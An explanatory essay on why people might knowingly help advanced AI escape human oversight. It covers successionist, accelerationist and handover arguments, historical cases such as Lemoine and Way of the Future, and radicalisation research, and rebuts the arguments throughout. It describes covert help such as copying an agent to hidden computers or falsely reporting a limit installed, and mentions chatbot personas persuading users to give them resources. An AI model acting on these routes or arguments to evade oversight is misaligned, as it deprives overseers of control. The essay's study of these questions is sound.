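# Why some people may side with advanced AI against human oversight

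## What it means to side with AI against human oversight

Siding with AI against human oversight means knowingly favouring an AI system's freedom from the people whose job is to inspect it, correct it, restrict it or shut it down. This can take the form of private belief, public argument or action. The subject is a small part of research on "loss of control", the worry that people may one day be unable to stop or redirect the AI systems they have built. Most of that research assumes a conflict between AI and humanity, in which a few people help an AI because it has tricked them. Some people might also help on purpose, because they think the AI is right, love it, expect to gain, or trust it more than they trust governments and companies. Few cases of active help have been documented, so most claims about the prospect rest on surveys, the behaviour of chatbot users and comparisons with older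 movements.

### Oversight, containment and autonomy

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to schedule its operating theatres. One evening the duty manager notices that the agent has moved eleven patients without giving a reason. She cannot make sense of its log, so she switches the agent off until an engineer can look at it in the morning.

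Human oversight is the ability of authorised people to inspect an AI system, correct it, restrict it or shut it down. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep the system within the access it has. For example, a hospital might give an AI agent a password for the operating theatre timetable but not for the payroll, and require two members of staff to sign before anyone widens its permissions. Engineers often use "AI autonomy" to mean how long a system can work without asking for help. The hospital's agent could have plenty of autonomy in that sense while a manager could still stop it. Here, autonomy means freedom from oversight, where the system goes on acting whether or not anyone with authority over it agrees.

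In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even researchers who write at length about losing control seldom define it. Most of the definitions they review describe people failing to constrain an AI system. They define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people could lose control of their food supply even if no AI had seized it, and they could keep control of what they care about without directly commanding every AI.

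The narrower sense, oversight, suits this question better because a person can oppose it at a specific time and place. Two of Chin and colleagues' points help explain why someone would. First, control always belongs to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it, and a person who never had a say over an AI system may feel no loss when its managers lose control. Second, philosophers dispute whether controlling AI is good. Nyholm argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Vacek answered in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is desirable.

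### A ladder of support

Support for an AI system's freedom comes in degrees, and the hospital can illustrate four of them.

1. Private sympathy: a nurse thinks it wrong to switch the agent off, and says so only at home.
2. Public advocacy: she writes to a newspaper or joins a campaign to abolish the off switch.
3. Refusal to cooperate with a restriction: an engineer whose manager tells him to install a tighter limit declines to her face and takes the consequences.
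4. Secret active help: the engineer reports that he has installed the limit and leaves it off, or copies the agent to a computer that the hospital does not know about.

Sympathy and advocacy are lawful. An engineer who openly refuses to do a task may lose his job, but his manager knows he has refused and can ask someone else. If he secretly helps the AI, she does not know the system's true state and so cannot oversee it.

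Research on political radicalisation gives good reason to think that most people who hold radical opinions never take radical action. In *QAnon*, the psychologists Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) rank opinion and action on two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid runs from neutrality to feeling that radical action is a personal moral duty. The action pyramid runs from doing nothing, through legal activism and law-breaking, to killing. Moskalenko and McCauley applied this scheme to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a satanic cabal. In one poll, 17% of US adults endorsed a QAnon belief, which the two psychologists project to about 36 million people. By late February 2021, researchers had counted 56 QAnon followers who had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including the storming of the Capitol. Among US Muslims, about 3% told pollsters that jihad was a personal moral obligation,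 which projects to some 75,000 people. Researchers linked fewer than 100 US Muslims to terrorism between 2016 and 2018.

Neither comparison is precise. The poll behind the 3% had 211 respondents, so 3% is about six people, and the count of QAnon offenders was made only seven weeks after the Capitol riot. Still, the gap would be very wide even if either comparison were off by a factor of ten.

The ladder sorts conduct, but people need not climb it rung by rung. In START's *Understanding political radicalization*, a summary from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, McCauley and Moskalenko say that 99% of people with radical ideas never act, and that many people act without holding radical ideas. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) asked American and Ukrainian students, and a representative panel of Americans, how ready they were to take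 legal and illegal political action. The two kinds of readiness were related to some extent but distinct, and the results gave only mixed support to the popular idea of a conveyor belt from activism to radicalism. So the engineer might leave the limit off one night without ever having signed a petition. The nurse who never acts may still matter, as part of the opinion he sees around him. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to how perceived mass opinion encourages or discourages violence.

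It is unclear how far these ratios apply to AI. Moskalenko and McCauley counted crimes, including murder. Secretly helping an AI system might require only copying a file, which people who would never hurt anyone could do alone. The share of sympathisers who act could therefore be higher than among political radicals, though this is a guess.

### People who resemble willing helpers

Many people could loosen an AI system's restraints without siding with it. The simplest case is deception, as when a clerk resets a password because a message seems to come from the manager.

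People who help an AI because they are paid or threatened are harder to classify. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) imagines ways AI could kill everyone. In one scenario, a social media AI sends a slightly menacing robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company. The employee, partly bribed and partly afraid, copies out the source code of a far more capable system. This person wants money and safety, and doesn't care whether the AI goes free. Later, the AI systems announce that they have taken over, and a minority of humanity, more than a few per cent but under half, accepts them as its government in order to "ally with a rising power". These people are also self-interested, but unlike the employee they want the AI to win, because their own advantage depends on it, so they count as siding with it.

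Someone who uses AI to gain power for himself is not siding with AI against human oversight. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute, raises the possibility that developers would manipulate a superintelligent system for personal gain. A developer who removes the safeguards so that the system obeys only him has made himself the overseer, so the system is still under human oversight. The commentary also mentions charlatans who have preyed on the fervour of new converts, and a movement for AI freedom could well have such a leader but sincere followers.

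Most opponents of AI regulation also want humans in charge. The owner of a software firm who lobbies against a licensing law expects to control the off switch herself. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's invented scenarios, the staff of robotics companies become more loyal to their employers than to their countries and speak with contempt of the "legacy authorities", but their dispute is over which humans should rule.

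AI welfare advocates argue that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral or legal protection. This view is compatible with oversight. An advocate might ask the hospital to store its agent instead of deleting it, without objecting to the manager's switch. Others come closer to opposing oversight. In *The Hypocrisy of “AI Alignment” Talk*, Mawhorter (2025) promises to welcome AI "comrades", rejects both AI overlords and AI servants or slaves, and offers to help turn either into comrades if they ever appear. Whether that would mean opposing oversight depends on what the help involved. For now, the offer is a conditional opinion, published under Mawhorter's own name, about machines that Mawhorter does not expect soon.

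### Four motives

An April Fools' essay on an internet forum, which its writer calls half serious, begins to classify people who would knowingly help a dangerous AI by their motives. The writer observes that forecasts of disaster leave these people out, assuming that the AI either acts alone or manipulates people who would recoil if they knew its aims. The essay divides the willing helpers into "rationalists", who share the AI's goals, and "believers", who care about the AI itself as they would a friend or lover and will support whatever it wants. If the AI wanted an endless supply of paperclips, rationalists would help because they valued paperclips that highly, while believers would fight for the AI even if they preferred staples. The writer thinks believers are more dangerous because they would be devoted and hard to detect, but admits to offering no numbers.

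The division is useful but incomplete. It omits people who neither share the AI's goals nor care about the AI, but expect to do better on the winning side. It also omits people who think the humans in charge are worse than the AI. Finally, it starts from an AI that intends to cause a catastrophe, whereas a real helper may well believe the system is harmless.

A more complete list has four motives. Conviction is the belief that the AI's freedom is right, or would be good for the world. It motivates the essay's rationalists and also successionists, who hold that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Attachment is a bond of friendship, love or loyalty to a particular system, such as many users professed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Expected reward is the hope of favour from a future AI power, or the fear of its anger. Distrust of human rulers leads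 people to prefer the risk of a free AI to leaving a company or government in control of it, even if they feel no warmth towards AI.

Most people would probably act from a mix of these motives. It helps to separate them because people with different motives should respond to different things. An argument against successionism will not persuade someone who is defending an AI they see as a friend, and someone who joined for a reward has a reason to leave once the AI seems likely to lose.

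### De Garis, Way of the Future and Lemoine

The forecast that advanced AI would split humanity dates back to at least August 1997, when Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told a mailing list what the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had said to *Wired*. De Garis set out the full forecast a decade or so later in *The Artilect War*. He predicted that "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of trillions of times more capable than people, would become possible this century. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to prevent this, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves. Cosmists would treat the project as a "scientist's religion" and see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. De Garis expected the Terrans to strike first, before the machines grew too strong, and the war to kill billions.

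De Garis forecast billions of deaths by extending a graph of war deaths since Napoleon, which is a poor basis for prediction. He also expected a handheld device storing a trillion trillion bits by about 2020, which has not arrived. The votes he took after his talks are more interesting. He asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out, and audiences divided somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public, and raising a hand commits them to nothing, but the votes do suggest that a stated risk of extinction is not enough by itself to make people unanimous. De Garis, who was building an artificial brain at the time, called himself ambivalent.

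In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, acted on such hopes by filing papers for a church called Way of the Future. Its purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* notes that "realization" could mean discovering a god that already exists or building one. The church wanted a "peaceful and respectful transition" in who runs the planet, from people to "people + 'machines'", as quoted in HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*. That describes sharing power more than surrendering it. The manifesto also raises the prospect of reward, saying it might matter for machines to see "who is friendly to their cause and who is not", as quoted in Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all*.

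The church never gained much influence. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) cites official records showing that it dissolved at the end of 2020. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, adds in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that its last $172,000 or so went to a civil rights fund, and that Levandowski announced a revival in November 2023 that he said involved a "couple thousand people". Epstein thinks a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk had more influence. It imagines a future AI that torments everyone who heard of it and failed to help bring it about, so the motive for helping is fear of punishment instead of expected reward. He concedes that many people who share such ideas may be joking.

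In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA and declared it sentient. Google suspended and later dismissed him. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reports that AI researchers were about as close to unanimous as they ever are that he was wrong. Google said it suspended him for leaking confidential information and taking provocative steps such as seeking a lawyer for LaMDA. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) gives Lemoine's different account of the lawyer. According to Lemoine, LaMDA asked for an attorney, he invited one to his house, and LaMDA "chose to retain his services". He argued that every person deserves representation and that a person need not be human. He also said that Google had sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied.

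Lemoine's conviction and his attachment are hard to tell apart. He had a theory of personhood, but he also described the transcripts as a discussion with "one of my coworkers", in a post quoted in TechSpot's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient*. He belongs with the public advocates on the ladder because he broke his employer's rules openly and wanted a hearing for LaMDA, which is less extreme than helping it escape. His case matters mainly because he was an insider with authorised access to the system, and because a chatbot much weaker than those of 2026 was enough to win him over.

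### Why religious movements are the main comparison

Researchers have few cases to study directly, so they need evidence about people who give their loyalty to a power greater than themselves and expect it to remake the world. Scholars of new religious movements have spent decades gathering such evidence on how people join these groups, why they stay and what happens when a prophecy fails. Some groups devoted to AI already look similar. Mercer and Trothen, in *“New” New Religious Movements*, find that transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, has a shared doctrine of transcendence, prophets, quasi-sacred texts and practices that serve as rituals for some participants. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, describes the Turing Church, whose founder speaks of finding gods among the stars, building gods and becoming gods. She also shows that online parody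 and metaphor about AI gods can lend a new movement legitimacy by keeping people talking about it. These similarities do not make belief in AI an illness, and Singler warns against explaining religion as a pathology.

The comparison may mislead about how the groups are organized. Much of the classic research concerns tightly bounded communities with a leader and often a shared home. Mercer and Trothen note that transhumanists gather in loose networks, online forums and conferences, and that they align themselves with mainstream science, which many older movements defied. Findings about people who gave up their houses to live with fellow believers may not apply to people who can easily leave an online forum.

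The comparison with religion may also mislead about the object of devotion. An AI system replies to people at any hour, addresses them by name, and may come to hold real power. The religion scholar Randall Reed argues that a superintelligent AI might become an entity with god-like abilities. Singler replies that he underrates how much such scenarios owe to an apocalyptic culture that predates the machines. Both could be right. Studies of failed prophecy describe groups whose promised event did not happen, whereas people who expected machines to surpass their makers may see part of their prediction come true.

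## The arguments for letting AI out of human control

The people who would let AI out of human control include prominent scientists and executives. They argue that AI could be a better successor to humanity, that AI systems are our children, that preferring humans is a prejudice, or that succession is bound to happen anyway. A fifth argument compares rule by AI with rule by a few people who command the AI. A cruder, related argument is that those who help will be rewarded.

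The hospital engineer's manager wants a tighter limit on the scheduling agent. Most of these arguments, even if all their premises are true, would only give the engineer a reason to keep an open mind about who should run the world in a few centuries, not a reason to leave the limit off tonight.

### What the word "successionism" covers

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) defines successionism as the strong view that it is wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values, and that people should hand over the world to it even if humanity dies out as a result.

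That definition combines two claims that a 2026 essay series on the internet forum LessWrong separates. The writer, who opposes successionism, calls the first control successionism, which is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. The second, experiential successionism, is that a universe in which only AIs had experiences could be better than ours. A person could accept either claim without the other. Someone might want AIs to govern a thriving human population, or might welcome a distant universe of digital minds and still want every AI system today to have an off switch. Only the first claim conflicts with oversight, and the writer finds a mild version of it reasonable, in which incorruptible AIs make new forms of government possible.

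The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" for a different reason. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that it draws attention to one way of ending humanity as we know it and away from another that has more support in Silicon Valley. Successionists would let new, independent machines displace people. Many others want people to become a new kind of being themselves, by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, also cites the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then said he wanted people to be able to change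 their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Torres also counts these people as "pro-extinctionists", arguing that enhanced beings would have no reason to let ordinary humans keep using up resources. This is a prediction about how such beings would behave, and someone who hopes for coexistence can reject it. The distinction between the two groups is sound, and it matters here because they want different things from oversight. People who hope that AI will transform them need it to do what they want, so they have a reason to keep it under control.

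In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) doubts that people will merge with AI. He observes that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants this. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If he is right, people who hope to merge with AI may one day have to choose between controlling it and giving way to it.

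### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, has probably done more than anyone to develop the case that AI could deserve to replace us. In *Joscha Bach*, part of a series of interviews on the "worthy successor", he describes the subject as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Being human does not make a life valuable in itself. What counts is what a being can experience, understand and do.
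2. Future AI could exceed people in these respects by as much as people exceed rodents.
3. It is better for the more valuable beings to shape the future.
4. So humanity should try to create such beings and then let them take charge.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer, understands Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and step aside. Faggella says the successor should have more "potentia", which Shapiro explains as the spark of life.

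A common moral view supports the first premise. Most people think a person's death is worse than a mouse's, and would explain this by what a person can think and feel. Anyone who reasons this way has to admit that some possible being could matter more than people do.

The LessWrong series replies that nobody can name the quality that makes something valuable and then simply produce more of it. Its writer imagines a "forest successionist" who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever a walker says they like about trees. Abstract measures such as complexity fail too, because by one standard mathematical definition the most complex universe is random noise. One reader answered by imagining a superforest with redwood-sized trees that have natural handholds, glowing mushrooms that light the paths, and no ticks. The reader is right that a forest could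 be better than any we have. But people would judge the superforest, and the reader would not want it to replace every other forest. If an AI successor ruled by its own standards, people would have no assurance that they would be the judges or that it would not replace everything else.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers further replies in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay mostly about why such ideas spread. Kulveit argues that nobody yet understands consciousness, meaning or value very well, so replacing humanity might destroy things nobody has identified, perhaps permanently. Kulveit also thinks that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity should make the decision. Waiting does have a downside if the successor really would be better. Another reader of the LessWrong series asks what would follow if keeping humans in control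 caused enormous suffering among AI systems. That possibility is a reason to find out whether AI systems suffer and to treat them better if they do. Their overseers can do both without giving up oversight.

The AI people get may also fall short of the one they hope for. In Alexander's optimistic scenario, AIs with hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy and remember humanity fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and continues until it has used up the galaxy. He expects something in between by default. He thinks making a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

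Somebody has to inspect, test and correct AI systems to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one, so the worthy-successor argument gives the engineer a reason to install the limit. Faggella seems to see the need for some control. In *Stephen Ibaraki*, he interviews a guest about global coordination on advanced AI, and TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he wants the right amount of AI regulation, though almost anyone would agree with that.

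The reader with the superforest extends the argument to the present. The reader imagines that people will one day know an AI called Claude 17 that is so compassionate and intelligent that they would rather have it as a descendant than have children. The reader argues that anyone who expects to hold that view correctly in fifty years might as well adopt it today, and asks, "why not update all the way there right now?" But people in fifty years would have long experience of Claude 17, and nobody has such experience of any system running now. Similarly, a woman may expect to marry one day and trust her husband with her savings, but that expectation is no reason to give them to a stranger.

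### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "our progeny" and "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward and winner of computing's Turing Award, uses the comparison to argue against controlling AI. He reasons that AI systems are a kind of offspring because people made them and formed them from human knowledge. Good parents guide their children without controlling them for life, and are proud when the children surpass them, so he thinks people should teach AI systems well and then let them go.

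In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, Sutton asks whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison is misleading because turning off a child would kill it, whereas a duty manager who switches off a hospital's AI agent at night can switch it on again in the morning.

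In 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people could choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship mattered little, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand power to them. He thought people should raise AI the way parents raise children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their whole lives.

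The comparison also favours a slow release. Parents watch a small child closely for years, relax as they see how the child behaves, and eventually send an adult into a world with laws and police. An engineer who took the comparison seriously would loosen the agent's limits in stages, as its conduct justified, and with the agreement of the others responsible for it.

Kulveit objects that most people want their actual children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery, and neither would make the result legitimate. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". By that standard, the engineer would be wrong to leave the limit off in secret, because he would be imposing the change on his manager and on every patient whose operation the agent schedules.

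Sutton does not always sound so careful. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes his view that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". It also includes a reply from Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI, that Sutton and Larry Page want to play dice with humanity. Human extinction would not be a voluntary change unless everyone agreed to it.

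### The charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life of the future. Musk replied, in Alexander's retelling of a press report, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". He may have softened since. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one. This single social media post is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

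There is a serious argument that if a machine could suffer and hope, putting humans first merely because they are human would be a prejudice. Racism is wrong partly because a person's race has no bearing on how much their suffering matters, and many philosophers say the same about species. Being made of silicon would seem just as irrelevant.

According to a book that Price cites, Page held that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price he often hears AI researchers say that people who favour humans, instead of getting out of the way, are "infested with a reprehensible mind virus". Lanier thinks few people believe this but that those who do have great influence.

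Even if the premises are true and AIs deserve equal consideration, it does not follow that the best minds should win. Equal consideration would forbid AIs to trample on people, however clever the AIs are, just as it would forbid people to trample on AIs. Alexander imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Similarly, no one would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property come first, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

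The LessWrong series instead defends humanity by arguing that people may protect their own kind and have goals without justifying them objectively. A reader objects that the founders of AI companies could make the same argument about their businesses, and AIs could make it about the whole universe. This is a good objection, and Alexander's defence is stronger because it gives everyone the same rights.

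Oversight need not express a preference for humans. A hospital would suspend a surgeon who moved eleven patients and could not explain why, and nobody would call this prejudice against surgeons. If the scheduling agent turned out to have interests, the engineer might have a duty to hear it out or to object to its deletion, but he would still have no duty to free it from the rules that bind his colleagues.

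### Inevitability and the laws of physics

Sutton gave Patel a second argument, in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

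Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. The steps in his argument are plausible, but the first is less certain than he said, because countries that agree on little else have still banned chemical weapons. So is the last, because the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that they allow for a wide variety of futures. Sutton himself had said that some of the outcomes would be good and others bad.

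That gives the engineer little reason to act. If succession will happen whatever he does, his help is unnecessary. If his help would change when it happens, or which AI takes over, those things are not inevitable, and he needs some other reason to think the change would be an improvement. Kulveit adds that claims to know the arc of history deserve suspicion because "every genocidal ideology has made the same claim". The warning is fair, but a forecast is not false just because such ideologies have made similar claims.

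Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further and bases its case for succession on physics. One of the movement's founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". They say that when energy flows into matter from outside, the matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more of the energy and disperse it as heat. They attribute life, intelligence and markets to this tendency, and conclude that the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations. In their view, people should follow this "will of the universe" and don't need any particular allegiance to biological life. They also oppose top-down control, because they think it suppresses the variety that lets a civilisation adapt.

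*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, another LessWrong essay, first makes the obvious objection that what nature favours may not be good.

The essay points out that high infant mortality was once just as natural, and people did not feel bound to accept it. Gravity acts on people whether or not they choose to obey it, and if the universe had really settled the matter in the same way, no movement would be needed to bring the outcome about.

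The essay then checks the physics. England's derivation builds on a 1999 result by G. E. Crooks: the more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards, with the odds falling exponentially. England extended this to compare the chances of two possible end states. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities depends on four things:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium
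- how easily each process could reverse
- how much energy dissipates on average along the way
- how much that amount varies from one path to another

The e/acc argument relies on the third and neglects the rest, which can outweigh it. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does the bare soil left if the tree dies. Mercury receives and disperses roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. The universe as a whole does not meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows no energy enters it from outside. The essay finds no error in England's mathematics, but concludes that it cannot be used to predict which planets will have life, let alone that intelligence will fill the universe.

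The e/acc argument differs from the others in opposing some kinds of control now, mainly regulation and central planning. Its supporters want many competitors to be free to experiment, and a hospital that switches off its own scheduling agent is one of those competitors, so even a convinced accelerationist could install the limit.

### Rule by AI, or by a few people with AI

The most careful of the five arguments starts from a fear of human power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, supposes that somebody is going to seize the world, and asks whether an AI or a person using AI would be worse. Its case runs as follows:

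1. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can watch them closely. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty.
2. So future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.
3. A person willing to seize the world is likely to be much worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI is less likely to be either.
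4. An AI able to seize the world would also be clever enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes.

The main difficulty, Davidson acknowledges, is that the good behaviour of ordinary AI systems is weak evidence about an AI that seized power, because that AI's training would have failed. People also know much less about the range of possible AI values than about the range of human values, and the worst AIs could be very bad. He replies that training aims both to make an AI accept correction and to give it good values, and that the first aim could fail while the second partly succeeded. He also worries that future systems will learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward productivity more than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to people. On balance he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but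 he calls both serious risks.

Even if Davidson is right, he is comparing two disasters that most people would like to avoid. His conclusion that a dictator with AI might be worse than AI is an argument against oversight only if it also applies to other people in charge. Unlike a dictator, the hospital manager answers to a board, a regulator and the courts. Similar checks would help stop a would-be dictator from using AI to seize power. An engineer who feared that his employer was planning a coup would have a strong reason to refuse to help and to warn others, but a much weaker reason to release an AI whose values he could not check.

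By late 2026, people were actively debating a related proposal, "handover". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied supporting it, but Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's writings and more explicit statements by colleagues. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a recent essay in which Alexander favours building a godlike AI, making sure it is fully aligned, and then telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could be sure it was aligned, and how most of humanity would give its consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the alternatives to handover are all worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligent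 AI.

Handover would end oversight, but its supporters want the checks done first. The engineer who leaves the limit off tonight skips those checks, so the argument for handover doesn't support him unless he decides that he can do the checking for everyone.

The promise of reward is a cruder argument, but it is the only one that clearly favours acting early, since an AI would have little reason to reward people who joined after it had won. In one forum discussion, a commenter imagines living under an oppressive alien species that is building AI. The commenter would probably side with the AI, expecting it to be better than the aliens at repaying its friends. Another participant asks why AIs that keep their bargains could not trade with people under existing laws and make them rich enough to retire. A third imagines a merciless sociopath that can copy itself and will promise anything to gain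 power. It might keep every small promise until others could no longer punish it, then break the large ones.

The third commenter has found the main weakness. A helper has to help first, and by the time the reward is due, there may be nobody left who can enforce the deal. The AI might still reward the engineer out of gratitude, but he would be risking other people's safety on that as well as his own.

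### How the far future becomes a reason to act tonight

Sutton, in *The future of AI*, a summary of a talk, calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride. The same summary says they should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "we should not resist" succession. From remarks like these, a listener could easily put together the following:

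1. Digital minds will probably hold most of the power one day.
2. That could be a good thing.
3. So people should not resist it.
4. Limits on today's AI systems are a form of resistance.
5. So the engineer should leave the limit off.

Sutton does not draw the last conclusion, and his condition that change be voluntary counts against it. The argument first goes wrong at the third step, which replaces "could be good" with "will be good, however it happens". The fourth step then equates limiting a scheduling program with trying to hold back the next stage of the universe.

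Kulveit calls this kind of reasoning a motte-and-bailey, in which people defend a modest claim when challenged and return to a bolder one afterwards. The modest claim is that some form of succession may one day happen and be desirable. The bolder claim is that whatever succession comes about if nobody prevents it will be good.

To go from the modest claim to leaving the limit off, the engineer would also have to believe that this agent is among the AIs worth trusting, that he can judge this better than his colleagues, that the matter can't wait until they have examined it, and that he is entitled to decide for everyone else. Kulveit argues that no one alive today has the right to make extinction-level decisions for all future people, and a single hospital engineer has no more right to decide for everyone else.

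The engineer should also consider where he heard the argument. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy, and notes that some characters played by GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If the engineer came to believe the agent should be free after months of talking to it, he has good reason to go over the argument with someone else.

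## How people are drawn into radical movements

People who join a radical movement have often made friends with its members before accepting its doctrine. Most of the evidence comes from sociologists who studied new religions between the 1960s and the 1980s. They disagreed about much else, including whether recruits are lonely or unhappy and whether they choose freely.

### The first American Moonies

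*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes the first American followers of the Unification Church, often called Moonies after the church's Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. The two sociologists disguised the group and its members. A missionary they call Miss Lee came from Korea to a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. The group moved to a West Coast city at the end of 1960, after two women deserted their husbands and children and local people became hostile. Converts typically shared houses, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for more converts. They expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967.

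Lofland and Stark took part in the group's life from early 1962 to mid-1963. They also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest without joining. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts, most of them white, Protestant and under 35, and had complete information on 15. Some were only "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the belief but did not act on it, while "total converts" gave the group their time, money and energy.

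Lofland and Stark argue that becoming a total convert required seven conditions. They compare the sequence to a funnel because each condition reduces the number of people who might join. The first three describe the person before any contact with the group, and the other four concern meeting the group and what happens afterward. Nadia is a fictional recruit to a fictional group that expects a machine intelligence to take charge of the world and wants nobody to restrain it.

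1. The recruit feels a lasting and painful gap between her life and the one she wants. Nadia, who is 24, meant to be a great scientist and tests water samples for a utility company.
2. She understands her troubles in religious terms, and not as a matter for a psychiatrist or a political party. Nadia believes that everyone is on Earth for a reason.
3. She is dissatisfied with the religions she knows and thinks of herself as a seeker. Nadia has tried two churches and a meditation class.
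4. She meets the group at a turning point, when one course of life has ended or is about to. Nadia's contract has run out and she has just moved to a new city.
5. She forms a bond of affection with at least one member. After a public lecture Nadia gets talking to Tom, who invites her to supper with his housemates. She likes them enormously and thinks their ideas about the machine are silly.
6. She has no close ties outside the group, or none that pull her back. Nadia's parents live far away and she doesn't mention the suppers. After a few weeks she tells Tom that she has come to agree with him.
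7. She spends time with members every day. Nadia moves into the spare room. At breakfast the household reads the news for signs that the machine is near, and two months later she is giving the group her evenings and most of her pay.

The sixth condition makes Nadia a verbal convert. The seventh makes her what Lofland and Stark call a "deployable agent".

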